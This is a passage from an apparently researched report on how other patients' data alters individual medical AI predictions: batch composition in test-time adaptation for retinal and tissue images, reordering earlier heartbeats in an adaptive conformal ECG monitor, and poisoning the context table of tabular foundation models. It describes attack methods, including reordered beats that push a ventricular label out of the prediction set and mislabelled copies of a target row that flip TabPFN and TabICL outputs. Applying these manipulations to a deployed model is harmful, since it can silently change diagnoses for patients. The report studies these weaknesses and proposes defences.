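Medical studies more often vary the size of the batch than the images in it. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptive Diabetic Retinopathy Grading with Model Absence and Flowing Data*, tested models that grade retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. The five grades range from no disease to the most severe form. The researchers trained models on each of four datasets, from India, China and France, and adapted each model to the other three, making 12 combinations.

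The table shows their average results for TENT and a related method, SHOT-IM. The weighted kappa measures agreement with the correct grades and penalises large errors more heavily than small ones. It is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| Batch size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT-IM, accuracy (%) | 44.9 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 |
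| TENT, accuracy (%) | 56.3 | 57.1 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 59.3 | 53.9 |
| SHOT-IM, weighted kappa | 60.8 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 60.1 |
| TENT, weighted kappa | 25.1 | 30.2 | 39.7 | 47.2 | 54.1 | 59.2 | 60.1 |

When the batch size falls from 64 to 2, TENT's accuracy drops by only 3 percentage points, but its kappa drops by 34 points, so many of its errors must have become more serious. About half the images in these datasets show no disease, and a model that always answered "no disease" would have an accuracy of about 50 per cent and a kappa of 0. With small batches, TENT may have given that answer more often.

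These averages don't show how many individual images changed grade. TENT graded 56.3 per cent of images correctly with batches of 2 and 59.3 per cent with batches of 64. As few as 3 per cent of the images could have changed grade, or as many as 84 per cent, because the two accuracy figures guarantee only that about 16 per cent were graded correctly both times. The drop in kappa suggests that the true share is well above 3 per cent.

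Even comparing each image's grades at the two batch sizes wouldn't isolate the effect of the other images in the batch, because changing the batch size also changes how often the model updates itself. For the same set of images, batches of 2 lead to 32 times as many updates as batches of 64.

Su, Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by altering each image slightly and individually before the model processes it. TENT's accuracy then differed by only 0.4 points between the smallest and largest batches, and its kappa by 0.8. But the program that alters the images learns from them as they arrive, so the other images in a batch can still have some influence.

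Imam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T³*, use companions in a much more limited way. Their method has two versions of a model, a general one and a specialist trained on one kind of medical image, and blends their weights:

blended weights = (1 − λ) · general + λ · specialist

The method sets λ for each image based on how much the two models' predictions differ and how confident each prediction is. To save time, a second version averages λ over a batch and applies the same blend to every image in it. Suppose the target image's own λ is 1, which means using only the specialist model. Nothing changes if the other three images in the batch also have a λ of 1, but if each has a λ of 0.5, the average is 0.625 and the general model supplies 37.5% of the blend used for the target.

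Imam and colleagues tried batch sizes from 1 to 256 on images that differed from the specialist's training data. Average accuracy ranged from 60.2 to 61.4 per cent for blood cells, 67.5 to 69.1 for breast images, 55.8 to 57.5 for retinal photographs, and 45.3 to 46.9 for OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. This stability is plausible because the companions affect only one number. These averages don't measure the flip rate either.

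### When adaptation reinforces a mistake

Making a model's predictions more confident helps only if most of them are already right. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model already favours one class before it adapts. One of their datasets contains small images of breast tissue, each labelled as tumour or normal, from five hospitals. They adapted each model on 80 per cent of a new hospital's images and tested it on the other 20 per cent.

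A model trained at hospital 2 found tumours in 37.2 per cent of the test images from hospital 4 before adaptation and 47.6 per cent afterwards. The correct figure was 50.2 per cent. For hospital 5, where the correct figure was 50.4 per cent, the model found tumours in 15.0 per cent of the test images before adaptation and in none afterwards.

These figures imply that at least 15 per cent of the test images at hospital 5 went from tumour to normal, and that at least 10.4 per cent at hospital 4 changed label. The test images were the same before and after, and the model had not adapted to them, so other images caused every change. The comparison is between no companion images and a whole hospital's worth, which is a much larger change than replacing part of a batch. Still, it shows that companions can change many medical labels, for better or worse.

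Nielen and colleagues attribute the failure to how the network represents images. A new stain or scanner can shift many tumour images into the region that the model associates with normal tissue. Lowering entropy then makes the model more confident in the label it already gives these images, which pulls them further into that region. Each update starts from more lopsided predictions than the last. Their network normalises each image separately, so the other images in the batch could affect a prediction only through the weight updates.

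The average also hid this failure. Over all pairs of hospitals, TENT's mean balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 87.9 per cent, slightly better than the 87.4 per cent without adaptation. Yet for a substantial share of the pairs it fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Guha Majumdar and Saha found something similar in everyday photographs. Their three methods improved accuracy by 12 to 13 points on average, but each one reduced it in six or seven of the 75 conditions they tested. Most of these conditions involved mild faults that the unadapted model already handled well. At a hospital whose images barely differ from the training data, adaptation may therefore improve accuracy very little and could reduce it.

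Nielen and colleagues' remedy gives each predicted class equal influence on the updates. If the model labels 28 images in a batch of 32 as normal and four as tumour, each tumour image counts seven times as much as each normal one. This raised average accuracy on the breast-tissue images to 96.5 per cent and prevented every collapse. But the method is no less cohort-dependent, because how much an image counts now depends on how the model labels the other images in the batch. The hospitals' datasets contained about equal numbers of tumour and normal images, so the method might work less well in screening, where tumours are rare.

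### An audit of medical batches

A limited search found no study that keeps a medical image fixed, changes the other images in its batch and counts the flips. Such a study would not be difficult with DeepDR, one of the retinal datasets, which has 2,000 images. An auditor could shuffle the images, divide them into batches of 64 and record every image's grade, starting each batch from the same saved copy of the model. Each shuffle would take 32 batches, so 100 shuffles would take 3,200. Every image would then have 100 grades, each from a different mix of images in the batch, and comparing them would give the random baseline for the whole dataset.

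As with single cells, the auditor should also deliberately vary the mix of companions. The same target could appear once in a batch where nine in ten patients are healthy, as might happen in screening, and once in a batch where most have severe disease, as in a specialist clinic. The auditor could also search for the worst case by replacing three of the 63 companions, about 5 per cent, using only real photographs so that any flips come from batches a clinic could receive.

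The unadapted model supplies the base prediction, and the adapted model supplies the refined prediction. Running the audit once with only the statistics recalculated and once with only the weights updated would show which change causes the flips. If the model keeps its adjustments from one batch to the next, the auditor should also hold the current batch fixed and change the earlier ones.

Some researchers may already have suitable data. Imam and colleagues average their results over three runs with different random seeds. If the seeds put the images into different batches, comparing each image's saved predictions across the runs would give a rough flip rate for the batch version of their method.

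### Adapting to one image at a time

A model can also adapt to each image separately, which removes the influence of other patients only if the model returns to its original state afterwards. *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* (Dong, Konz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from continual adaptation, in which the model receives one image at a time but keeps what it learned from earlier ones. For example, Nielen and colleagues' method can work with batches of one by keeping a running average of its earlier predictions, so a batch size of 1 does not prove that a patient's result is independent of other patients.

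Joshi, Osuala and colleagues (2025), in *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training*, use a model that outlines tumours in breast MRI scans and reset it for every patient. They argue that hospitals need results for one patient at a time, and that even if a hospital could wait for a full batch, the scans might come from different scanners.

The test used 30 patients from each of two collections, TCGA-BRCA and ISPY1. The scores in the table measure the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

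| | TCGA-BRCA | ISPY1 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.625 | 0.659 |
| Normalisation with the scan's own statistics | 0.519 | 0.628 |
| Joshi and colleagues' method | 0.681 | 0.659 |
| Training that included labelled scans from the same collection | 0.701 | 0.725 |

Recalculating the statistics from one scan made the model worse, because one patient's scan doesn't represent everything a scanner produces. Joshi and colleagues' method keeps the statistics from training and adjusts the other weights so that the model produces consistent outlines when given the scan from three directions. This helped on TCGA-BRCA but made almost no difference on ISPY1. The ISPY1 result improved by about 0.04 when they used a network that had, from the start of training, normalised each image separately. The smaller gaps are uncertain because each group had only 30 patients and the patients differed greatly.

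Dong and colleagues also found that the best statistics to use varied by dataset. Their method makes several predictions, using the training statistics, the image's own statistics and mixtures of the two, then gives more weight to the confident predictions. Its overlap averaged 0.716 over 24 combinations of training and test data, compared with 0.640 without adaptation and 0.687 for the best other method.

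Both studies show that a model can gain from adapting to a single image, but they don't compare this with adapting to a large batch. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that single-image methods usually did worse than batch methods, though the size of the gap seems to vary widely. In *T³*, choosing the blend separately for each image gave an average accuracy of 58.05 per cent, compared with 58.17 per cent for batches of 32. It also took much longer, at least 1,260 seconds compared with 42, even with the values of λ calculated in advance. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), which used everyday images, accuracy was 43.53 per cent with batches of one and 43.59 per cent with batches of 64. But one of the methods that Nielen and colleagues tested on ImageNet-C fell from 46.8 per cent under standard conditions to 0.1 per cent with batches of one.

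A hospital could keep some of the information in a batch by adapting the model once to a fixed set of its own images and then freezing the model, much like the frozen reference data for gene signatures. In their tests, Nielen and colleagues similarly used one adapted model to label all the images they had set aside. The hospital would have to adapt the model again after replacing its scanner.

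## ECG monitoring when earlier heartbeats arrive in a different order

A heart monitor that adjusts itself as it runs can treat the same heartbeat differently depending on which beats it processed earlier and in what order. In *ConformalShift*, Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) tested the effect of order using recorded electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. Unlike their single-cell audit, which removed surrounding data, this test keeps all the earlier heartbeats and changes only their order.

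*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) had shown that the order of training examples alone can change what a model learns. Reordering the examples could stop a model from learning or make it learn behaviour the attacker had chosen, and a single badly ordered pass through the data could be enough to undo its progress. In the heartbeat study, the trained classifier stays the same, and the order of the beats affects only the thresholds the monitor applies to its output.

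### A set of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. The user chooses how often the set should contain the correct label, for example 90 per cent of the time. In the heartbeat study, each label's score is 1 minus its probability, and the set includes every label whose score is no higher than a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.92, a label needs a probability of at least 8 per cent to enter the conformal set. Suppose a classifier gives a beat an 85 per cent probability of being normal, 9 per cent of being ventricular (starting in the heart's lower chambers) and 6 per cent of being something else. The classifier alone would call the beat normal, but the conformal set is "normal or ventricular", so a doctor can see that the beat may need a second look.

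The standard method sets the threshold from past cases with known answers. For example, a program could take 99 diagnosed beats, sort the scores of their correct labels and use the 90th lowest as the threshold. The guarantee requires the new beat and the 99 old ones to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 beats is equally likely. The score of the new beat's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being within the threshold. The order of the 99 beats doesn't affect the threshold because the program sorts their scores.

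But one patient's heartbeats are seldom exchangeable over a whole day, because abnormal beats can come in runs and the signal can change when the patient moves. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) dealt with such changes by making the next prediction set larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. In their test on share prices, a version without this adjustment repeatedly failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae's shares during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to its 90 per cent target. However, the adjustment makes each prediction set depend on the sequence of earlier results.

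### How verified diagnoses move the threshold

Vashagh and Vashagh's monitor sorts heartbeats into five classes and keeps a separate threshold for each. When a verified diagnosis arrives, it changes only the threshold for that class:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.08 × (miss − 0.1)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the correct label and 0 if the set included, or covered, it. The target miss rate is 0.1 and the step size is 0.08. A missed ventricular beat raises the ventricular threshold by 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072, making it easier for that label to enter later sets. A covered ventricular beat lowers the threshold by 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008. One miss cancels out nine covered beats, so these updates alone would balance at a miss rate of one in ten.

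The threshold also decays towards its starting value of 0.92, closing 0.5 per cent of the remaining gap at each beat. If a miss has raised it to 0.992, half of the rise is gone after about 138 beats, or roughly two minutes.

When diagnoses are delayed by four beats, the monitor evaluates beat 100 with the diagnoses for beats up to 95, while those for beats 96 to 99 are still pending. The order of the beats therefore determines which diagnoses arrive in time. Suppose beats 95 and 96 are both ventricular, and the monitor missed the first and covered the second. By beat 100, the miss has raised the threshold by 0.072. If the two beats had come in the opposite order, the monitor would have received only the covered beat's diagnosis of the two, which lowers the threshold by 0.008. The difference is 0.080 before decay.

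### One beat in two orders

Vashagh and Vashagh give an example from a real recording, number 214 in the MIT-BIH database. The target was a ventricular beat that the classifier had misclassified. The classifier gave the ventricular label a probability of 9.36 per cent, so the beat's ventricular score was 0.9064.

In the original order, the ventricular threshold was 0.9592 when the target arrived. The minimum probability for including the label in the set was therefore 4.08 per cent, and the label was included. After Vashagh and Vashagh rearranged the preceding beats, the threshold was 0.8804 and the minimum was 11.96 per cent, so the label was excluded. The target's ECG trace, position and classifier probabilities were the same both times.

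The base prediction here is the classifier's single label, and the refined prediction is the set of labels. The base prediction stayed the same, but the refined prediction flipped by losing the ventricular label.

The threshold fell by 0.0788, close to the 0.080 in the two-beat example. Four more covered beats diagnosed in time would have lowered it by only about 0.032, so most of the fall must involve a missed beat. That beat's diagnosis may not have arrived in time, or the monitor may have covered the beat in the new order, because it uses the threshold in force when each beat arrives. Either way, the diagnosis of one earlier beat was probably enough to determine whether the set included the correct label.

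### Tests on two collections of recordings

The main data came from the *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005), which contains 48 half-hour recordings made at a Boston hospital between 1975 and 1979, with about 110,000 labelled heartbeats from 47 people. A second test used PhysioNet's *St Petersburg INCART 12-lead Arrhythmia Database* (2008), which contains 75 half-hour recordings from 32 patients, with over 175,000 labelled beats.

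Vashagh and Vashagh trained two classifiers, Extra Trees and HistGradientBoosting, and then froze them. Both combine many decision trees and used 21 summary measurements of each beat. On MIT-BIH, the adaptive monitor recovered 70.0 per cent of the ventricular beats that Extra Trees had missed and 73.2 per cent of those that HistGradientBoosting had missed. The sets contained an average of 1.5 labels for Extra Trees and 1.2 for HistGradientBoosting.

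The targets were ventricular beats that the classifier had missed but the monitor had recovered in the original order, so every flip was an error according to the database's labels. With Extra Trees, the researchers could rearrange the 24 beats before the target, moving each by at most eight places. With HistGradientBoosting, the limits were 16 beats and four places. A computer search replayed the monitor on many permitted orders and chose the one that lowered the threshold most. For the random baseline, they tried 128 random orders per target within the same limits.

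They chose these settings on one group of MIT-BIH recordings and confirmed the results on others. They then used the same settings on INCART without further tuning. To test the effect of the displacement limit, they also halved it for Extra Trees.

| Recordings | Classifier | Largest move | Targets flipped by the search | Random orders that caused a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH confirmation | Extra Trees | 8 places | 4 of 6 | 4.4% |
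| MIT-BIH confirmation | HistGradientBoosting | 4 places | 6 of 10 | 12.0% |
| INCART | Extra Trees | 8 places | 5 of 15 | 5.0% |
| INCART | HistGradientBoosting | 4 places | 5 of 15 | 4.5% |
| MIT-BIH confirmation | Extra Trees | 4 places | 1 of 6 | 1.4% |
| INCART | Extra Trees | 4 places | 4 of 15 | 4.5% |

The search also flipped 17 of 27 Extra Trees targets and 35 of 71 HistGradientBoosting targets across all the MIT-BIH test recordings. These larger samples include the recordings used to choose the settings, so they are weaker confirmation than their size suggests.

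Halving the displacement limit reduced flips from four to one on MIT-BIH, but only from five to four on INCART, so it is unclear how much protection a tighter limit gives.

### How much the results support

These experiments tested fixed inputs directly and showed that changing the order of earlier heartbeats can turn a correct label into an incorrect one. They provide much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in a hospital.

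The flip rates are very uncertain because there were so few targets. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 30 to 90 per cent for four flips in six targets, 31 to 83 per cent for six in ten, and 15 to 58 per cent for five in 15. The INCART tests also used only one random seed and ten test patients. MIT-BIH isn't a typical group of patients, since its creators chose 25 of the 48 recordings to include uncommon but clinically important rhythms.

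The comparison with random orders is less clear than it looks because Vashagh and Vashagh don't report how many targets flipped in at least one random order. The random rate of 4.4 per cent is a share of all 768 random orders tried, so about 34 of them caused a flip. If these were spread over four targets, 128 random attempts per target would have flipped as many targets as the search did. For HistGradientBoosting, about 154 of 1,280 random orders caused a flip. With 128 attempts per target, these must have involved at least two of the ten targets. Vashagh and Vashagh conclude that success depends on selecting specific orders. That is probably right for a single attempt, but the reported rates don't show whether it holds over 128 attempts.

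They also give their attacker unusual advantages by assuming that it knows everything about the classifier and the monitor and can control the order of transmission. The attacker must also know which beat is the target before it rearranges the earlier ones. This is easy with a finished recording, but in live monitoring the attacker would have to hold beats back until the target appeared, and the delay might be noticeable.

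The delay in the diagnoses raises a bigger doubt about how the results apply to hospitals. The delay was four beats for Extra Trees and two for HistGradientBoosting, so a verified diagnosis reached the monitor within a few seconds, faster than any doctor reviews heartbeats. The MIT-BIH recordings don't contain real delays, because two cardiologists reviewed the labels afterwards. If the delay were 24 beats, or about 20 seconds, none of the diagnoses for the 24 rearranged beats would arrive before the target, so rearranging the beats could not affect the target's threshold. An attacker would have to rearrange a much longer stretch or interfere with the diagnoses separately, and the study tested neither.

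Research on late feedback suggests that realistic delays cause other difficulties. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, studied forecasts whose outcomes arrive a fixed number of steps later. With a delay of five steps, the method behaves like five interleaved sequences, each learning only from its own results. In their simulations, the harm often depended on how long the delay was relative to how long old errors stay informative. A doctor's verdict that arrives an hour late may describe a rhythm that has since changed. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that a system may lack the resources to track every prediction until its feedback comes, so some verdicts may never arrive.

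Each diagnosis changes only its own class's threshold, which also limits the likely harm. Rearranging the earlier beats can change the ventricular threshold only if at least one of them is ventricular, so the target is never the patient's first ventricular beat in that stretch, and a doctor may already know about the earlier ones. Losing one more label could still matter, for instance by making a run of abnormal beats look shorter, but the study did not examine alarms or doctors' decisions.

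Vashagh and Vashagh tested only one update rule, so monitors that adapt differently may be more or less sensitive to the order of earlier beats. They also report no collateral change, although a new order can change the sets given to the rearranged beats as well as the set given to the target beat.

### What high average coverage means for one beat

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label. Gibbs and Candès proved that their method's miss rate approaches its target over time for any sequence of data, including one arranged by an adversary. After T predictions, the difference between the actual and target miss rates is at most

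(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting miss level and γ is the step size. With values of 0.1 and 0.005, as in their experiments, this is 181/T. For a half-hour recording of 2,000 beats, the guarantee allows a miss rate anywhere between about 1 and 19 per cent. For a day of 100,000 beats, the range narrows to between 9.8 and 10.2 per cent. But even then, the guarantee doesn't specify which 10,000 beats the method may miss.

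Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) show in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that a method can achieve perfect average coverage with useless prediction sets, which contain either every possible answer or none. A heart monitor that listed all five classes for nine beats out of ten and no class for the tenth would have exactly 90 per cent coverage, but a doctor would learn nothing from it about any beat.

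The threshold would not settle on stable data either. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that with a constant step size, the threshold keeps moving after every observation, so the chance of covering the next case keeps fluctuating. Vashagh and Vashagh's monitor also uses a constant step, so its ventricular threshold stays just as sensitive to the next diagnosis even after a long record of good performance.

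Gibbs and Candès's guarantee does not strictly apply to this monitor, because its thresholds also decay towards their starting value. Its coverage on MIT-BIH was still above the target, at about 94 per cent overall with Extra Trees and 97 per cent for ventricular beats. But the 97 per cent includes many beats that the classifier had already identified correctly. Coverage was only 70 per cent among the beats the classifier had missed, where the monitor was needed.

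Like accuracy, average coverage barely changes when an attack affects only a few beats. If the monitor covers 969 of 1,000 ventricular beats and reordering the earlier beats removes the correct label from four of them, coverage falls only from 96.9 to 96.5 per cent.

### Protecting the order

Vashagh and Vashagh suggest authenticating timestamps, rejecting stale feedback and limiting unusually large changes in a threshold. They tested none of these, but their experiment with a smaller displacement limit gives some support for restricting how far out of order messages can arrive.

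Ordinary authentication of each message would not detect the rearrangement. The FDA's nonbinding guidance on medical-device cybersecurity describes authentic information as coming from a known, trusted source and not having been altered in transit, and every rearranged heartbeat meets both conditions. The guidance also recommends protecting critical communications, such as potentially harmful commands, against replay, in which someone sends an old message again. One method is to give each message a number that the sender uses only once, which would stop duplicates, but the rearranged sequence contains none. An authenticated timestamp or a running count would let the monitor detect beats that arrived out of order and restore the original sequence.

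Sorting adds a delay because the monitor must wait for late messages. If beats can be up to eight places out of order, the wait might be about seven seconds at a normal heart rate. The monitor could avoid delaying urgent alarms by evaluating each beat immediately and revising its set of beats once the missing messages arrive.

A monitor that rejects stale feedback would discard a late diagnosis of a missed ventricular beat, so the threshold would not get the 0.072 increase that would have made the next such beat easier to recover. It might be safer to flag the gap and keep uncertain ventricular labels in the set until someone has checked it.

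A limit on sudden threshold changes might not detect this kind of attack. A covered beat lowers the threshold by only 0.008, and delaying a missed beat's diagnosis keeps the threshold from rising, so an unusual drop may never occur. Smaller steps would reduce the effect of each diagnosis but also slow the monitor's response to a real change in the patient's heart.

Gui and colleagues propose a method that might reduce this conflict. It sets the threshold from all past scores, as in the example with 99 beats, and overrides the result only when the long-run miss rate is about to leave a permitted range. With hundreds of past scores, one late diagnosis would usually move the threshold very little. They proved that the long-run guarantee doesn't worsen the rate at which coverage errors accumulate on stable data if the permitted deviation shrinks no faster than 1/√T, but a stricter guarantee does.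 They did not test the method on ECGs or with delayed diagnoses.

A monitor could also show how close each decision was. In the published case, the ventricular label was included in the original set by a margin of 0.0528, but the order of two beats can change the threshold by 0.080. The monitor could mark any label with a margin below 0.080 as sensitive to order, with almost no extra computation.

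## Models that read a table of labelled patients

In the heartbeat study, the diagnosis of an earlier beat could affect a later result only by moving a threshold. Tabular foundation models use other people's diagnoses more directly. For each prediction, they read a table of patients with known outcomes, called the labelled context, so changing one row can change a new patient's result.

### Prediction without training on the table

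Developers train a tabular foundation model once, usually on millions of artificial tables. For each table, the model receives some rows with their labels and predicts the labels of the rest, so it learns a general method for predicting from labelled rows. A hospital can then give the model its own table of labelled patients and a new patient's data. The model returns a probability for each possible label in one pass, without changing its parameters.

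*Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) describes this output as an approximate Bayesian prediction. Bayesian prediction starts with a view of which patterns are likely and revises it to fit the evidence. Here the starting view comes from the artificial tables, and the evidence is the labelled context.

TabPFN and TabICL are two models that can read a table of labelled patients. Researchers have used TabPFN to diagnose strokes, predict the outcome of tuberculosis treatment and estimate blood levels of the antibiotic vancomycin, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a recent version. An earlier report, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), notes that medical applications often have very little data. This scarcity is much of the reason the models are appealing, but each row in a small table probably has more influence on the predictions.

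### Predicting clinical outcomes from gene expression

Wang, Purucker and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to gene expression in *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms*. Their model, PRTS, uses the gene readings and outcomes of one group of patients to predict a diagnosis, a measured value or survival for others. They trained it on 6.0 million tasks built mainly from 581,503 public RNA profiles. Because different studies measure different genes, PRTS identifies each gene by a random code instead of its name. It makes four predictions with different codes and averages them, so two runs on the same data could differ slightly unless the auditor fixes the codes.

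Wang and colleagues tested PRTS on 175 tasks from cohorts they had set aside and on 44 tasks from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They scored it by the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On the set-aside cohorts, PRTS averaged 0.376 and TabPFN averaged 0.363. On The Cancer Genome Atlas, PRTS averaged 0.385 and TabPFN averaged 0.365. For a yes-or-no outcome, 0.376 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69, so many individual predictions must be uncertain. PRTS did better than TabPFN when the context included patients from the same cohort as the new patient. When the context came from a different cohort, PRTS did about as well as TabPFN and a standard regression.

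When the context and the new patients come from the same cohort, one new patient can't affect another's result, because PRTS compares each new patient only with the context and rescales the genes using only the context. When the context comes from a different cohort, the software first rescales each cohort by its own means and standard deviations, so the other new patients affect a patient's result in the same way as in the breast-cancer studies.

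Wang and colleagues changed the context in several ways but reported only average performance. In the Cancer Genome Atlas tasks large enough for this test, the rank correlation rose from 0.264 with 32 labelled patients to 0.437 with the full context. In the tests across cohorts, adding 20 labelled patients from the new cohort raised the correlation from 0.341 to 0.389. The correlation fell by 0.023 when the context contained nobody from the sites that supplied the new patients' tissue.

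The data needed to calculate a flip rate may already exist. The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar sites gives the same patients two different contexts, and Wang and colleagues have published predictions for individual patients. In another application, PRTS reads eight random selections of two to four reference cohorts and averages the eight predictions for each new patient. An auditor could compare those eight predictions with one another.

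### One false copy of the target

In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) changed the context rows while keeping each target input the same. He used 30 public two-class datasets, with contexts of 432 to 2,400 rows. For each target, he replaced one to five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target that had the wrong label. As a control, he put copies with the true label in the same places.

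He chose 1,480 targets and counted flips only among those that each model had labelled correctly before any changes, which were 1,307 for TabICL and 1,316 for TabPFN. For comparison, he trained three conventional models from scratch on every altered table. The table shows the average flip rates over the 30 datasets.

| Copies with the wrong label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
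| TabPFN | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Random forest | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

Only one target in the whole study flipped in the control arm. The two arms differed only in whether the label was false, so the false label must have caused the flips in the other arm. A single true copy also corrected 79 per cent of the errors that TabICL had made without it, and 84 per cent of TabPFN's.

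The control arm replaces rows with true copies, which support the original prediction. These copies could therefore hide flips that losing the replaced rows would otherwise have caused. A random baseline would use other genuine rows instead, but Alparslan did not run one.

The attack barely affected performance on other rows. Their AUROC changed by at most 0.001 on average, and by no more than about 0.010 in any one dataset. But AUROC measures how well a model ranks the rows in a group, so these figures don't measure the collateral change.

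The weakness also appears in conventional models, which do not read a context. The random forest has a high flip rate because each of its 100 trees trains on a random sample of rows, drawn with replacement, that includes any given row about 63 per cent of the time. The trees keep splitting the data until each final group has only one label, so a tree trained on the false copy puts the target in the copy's group and gives it the false label. These trees are enough for a majority. The only targets that did not flip after one false copy was added had a genuine duplicate in the table.

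Logistic regression fits one weight per measurement to the whole table, so a single row has little effect. Without an attack, it was also the least accurate model, with a mean AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN. CatBoost combines many small decision trees. Its predictions flipped about as often as TabICL's, but on different datasets.

Only two of the 30 datasets clearly concern medical diagnosis. One, called wdbc, contains measurements of cells from breast lumps, and the other, mammography, describes spots on breast X-rays. A third, eeg-eye-state, uses recordings of brain activity to tell whether a person's eyes are open. Most of the others have nothing to do with medicine, such as those on house prices and wine. With one false copy, the flip rates were:

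| | Breast lumps | Mammography | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 43% | 20% | 100% |
| TabPFN | 90% | 29% | 100% |
| Random forest | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| CatBoost | 100% | 43% | 49% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 3% | 7% |

Three false copies flipped the predicted label of every breast-lump target in both TabICL and TabPFN, and of about 85 per cent of the mammography targets. Five of the 50 mammography targets had genuine duplicates in the context, and one had 708. These duplicates probably explain why about one mammography target in seven kept its label even with five false copies. The rates are rough because each is based on fewer than 50 targets.

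### How one row changes the answer

TabPFN's last step is a weighted vote. It gives every context row a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the probability of a label is the total weight of the rows that have it. A false copy usually doesn't win the vote alone. Among the targets that flipped after one false copy, the copy had 31 per cent of the weight on average. Genuine rows with the same label had 45 per cent, up from 11 per cent before the attack, and together with the copy they outweighed the rows with the true label.

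So the false copy mostly works by making TabPFN give more weight to real patients who have the same label as the copy. *The Standardization Trap* (2026) found this effect in all five models it tested and calls it "joint processing", which means that one context label changes how much other rows count. Three false copies together had 72 per cent of the weight, enough to determine the prediction on their own.

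TabICL turns each row into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the row, and a small network then chooses the label from the target's embedding. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that they could reproduce most of TabICL's predictions by averaging the embeddings in each class and giving the target the class with the nearest average.

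Alparslan found that one false copy among hundreds of rows barely moved the class averages used by that rule, but it moved the target's embedding towards the wrong class. Before the attack, an average of about one of the 25 genuine rows nearest to a target's embedding belonged to the wrong class. For targets that flipped after one false copy, the average was about 21. The target's measurements stayed the same, but its embedding also depended on the context.

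### Genuine rows and scattered errors

False copies are an extreme change, and a hospital is more likely to choose its context badly than to forge it. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested an unfavourable choice of genuine rows with correct labels. For each row i, they calculated its distance to the nearest row of the other class:

dᵢ = min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, over all rows j with a different label

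They then filled up to 20 per cent of a 2,000-row context with the rows with the smallest distances. These rows lie close to the boundary between the classes, so one might expect them to confuse the model.

The selection caused no systematic loss of accuracy. On one dataset, TabPFN's accuracy fell from 99.76 per cent with a random context to 99.60 per cent with the most biased one, and TabICL's from 99.78 to 99.70 per cent. Accuracy on the hardest tenth of the test cases did not decline steadily either.

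The data came from network security, where the task was to tell attacks from ordinary traffic, and the figures are average accuracies over five trials. Nassiri and colleagues did not track whether the predictions for individual test cases changed, but the averages limit how many can have done so. With two classes, a case can get different labels in two runs only if one of the labels is wrong. TabPFN's error rates were 0.24 and 0.40 per cent, so at most 0.64 per cent of the test cases changed label, if both runs used the same cases, as the design implies.

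That is good evidence of stability on an easy task, but it is not much evidence about medicine. The classes are so far apart that even the rows nearest the boundary may leave little doubt about how to classify the others. PRTS's tasks are much harder, and many of its patients must already be close to the boundary. Nassiri and colleagues also tried only one way of choosing rows, and warn against concluding that selection is harmless in general.

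They also tested false labels by relabelling some of the attack traffic in the context as ordinary. When 5 per cent of the labels were false, both models stayed at least 99 per cent accurate. At 20 per cent, TabPFN was still 98.9 per cent accurate, but TabICL fell to 88.2 per cent. Alparslan's false copies never made up more than 1.2 per cent of the context. A false label's position relative to the target therefore seems to matter far more than the number of false labels.

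Biloš and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They altered the context on 24 datasets and measured the change in average accuracy. Changing the labels of the rows that were closest on average to all the others lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points for TabPFN, 3.3 for TabICL and 2.8 for a third model, Mitra. Mislabelling rows near the boundary between classes lowered it by 1.2 to 1.7 points, and adding mislabelled data at the centre of a class lowered it by 0.3 points or less. These losses, too, are only a minimum for the share of predicted labels that changed.

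### When a flip is a fault

The other cases in this report mostly treat a flip as a warning sign. That is harder to justify for a model designed to learn from the table it is given, because the table would be useless if the model's answers never depended on the labelled patients. Whether a flip is a fault depends on what changed in the context.

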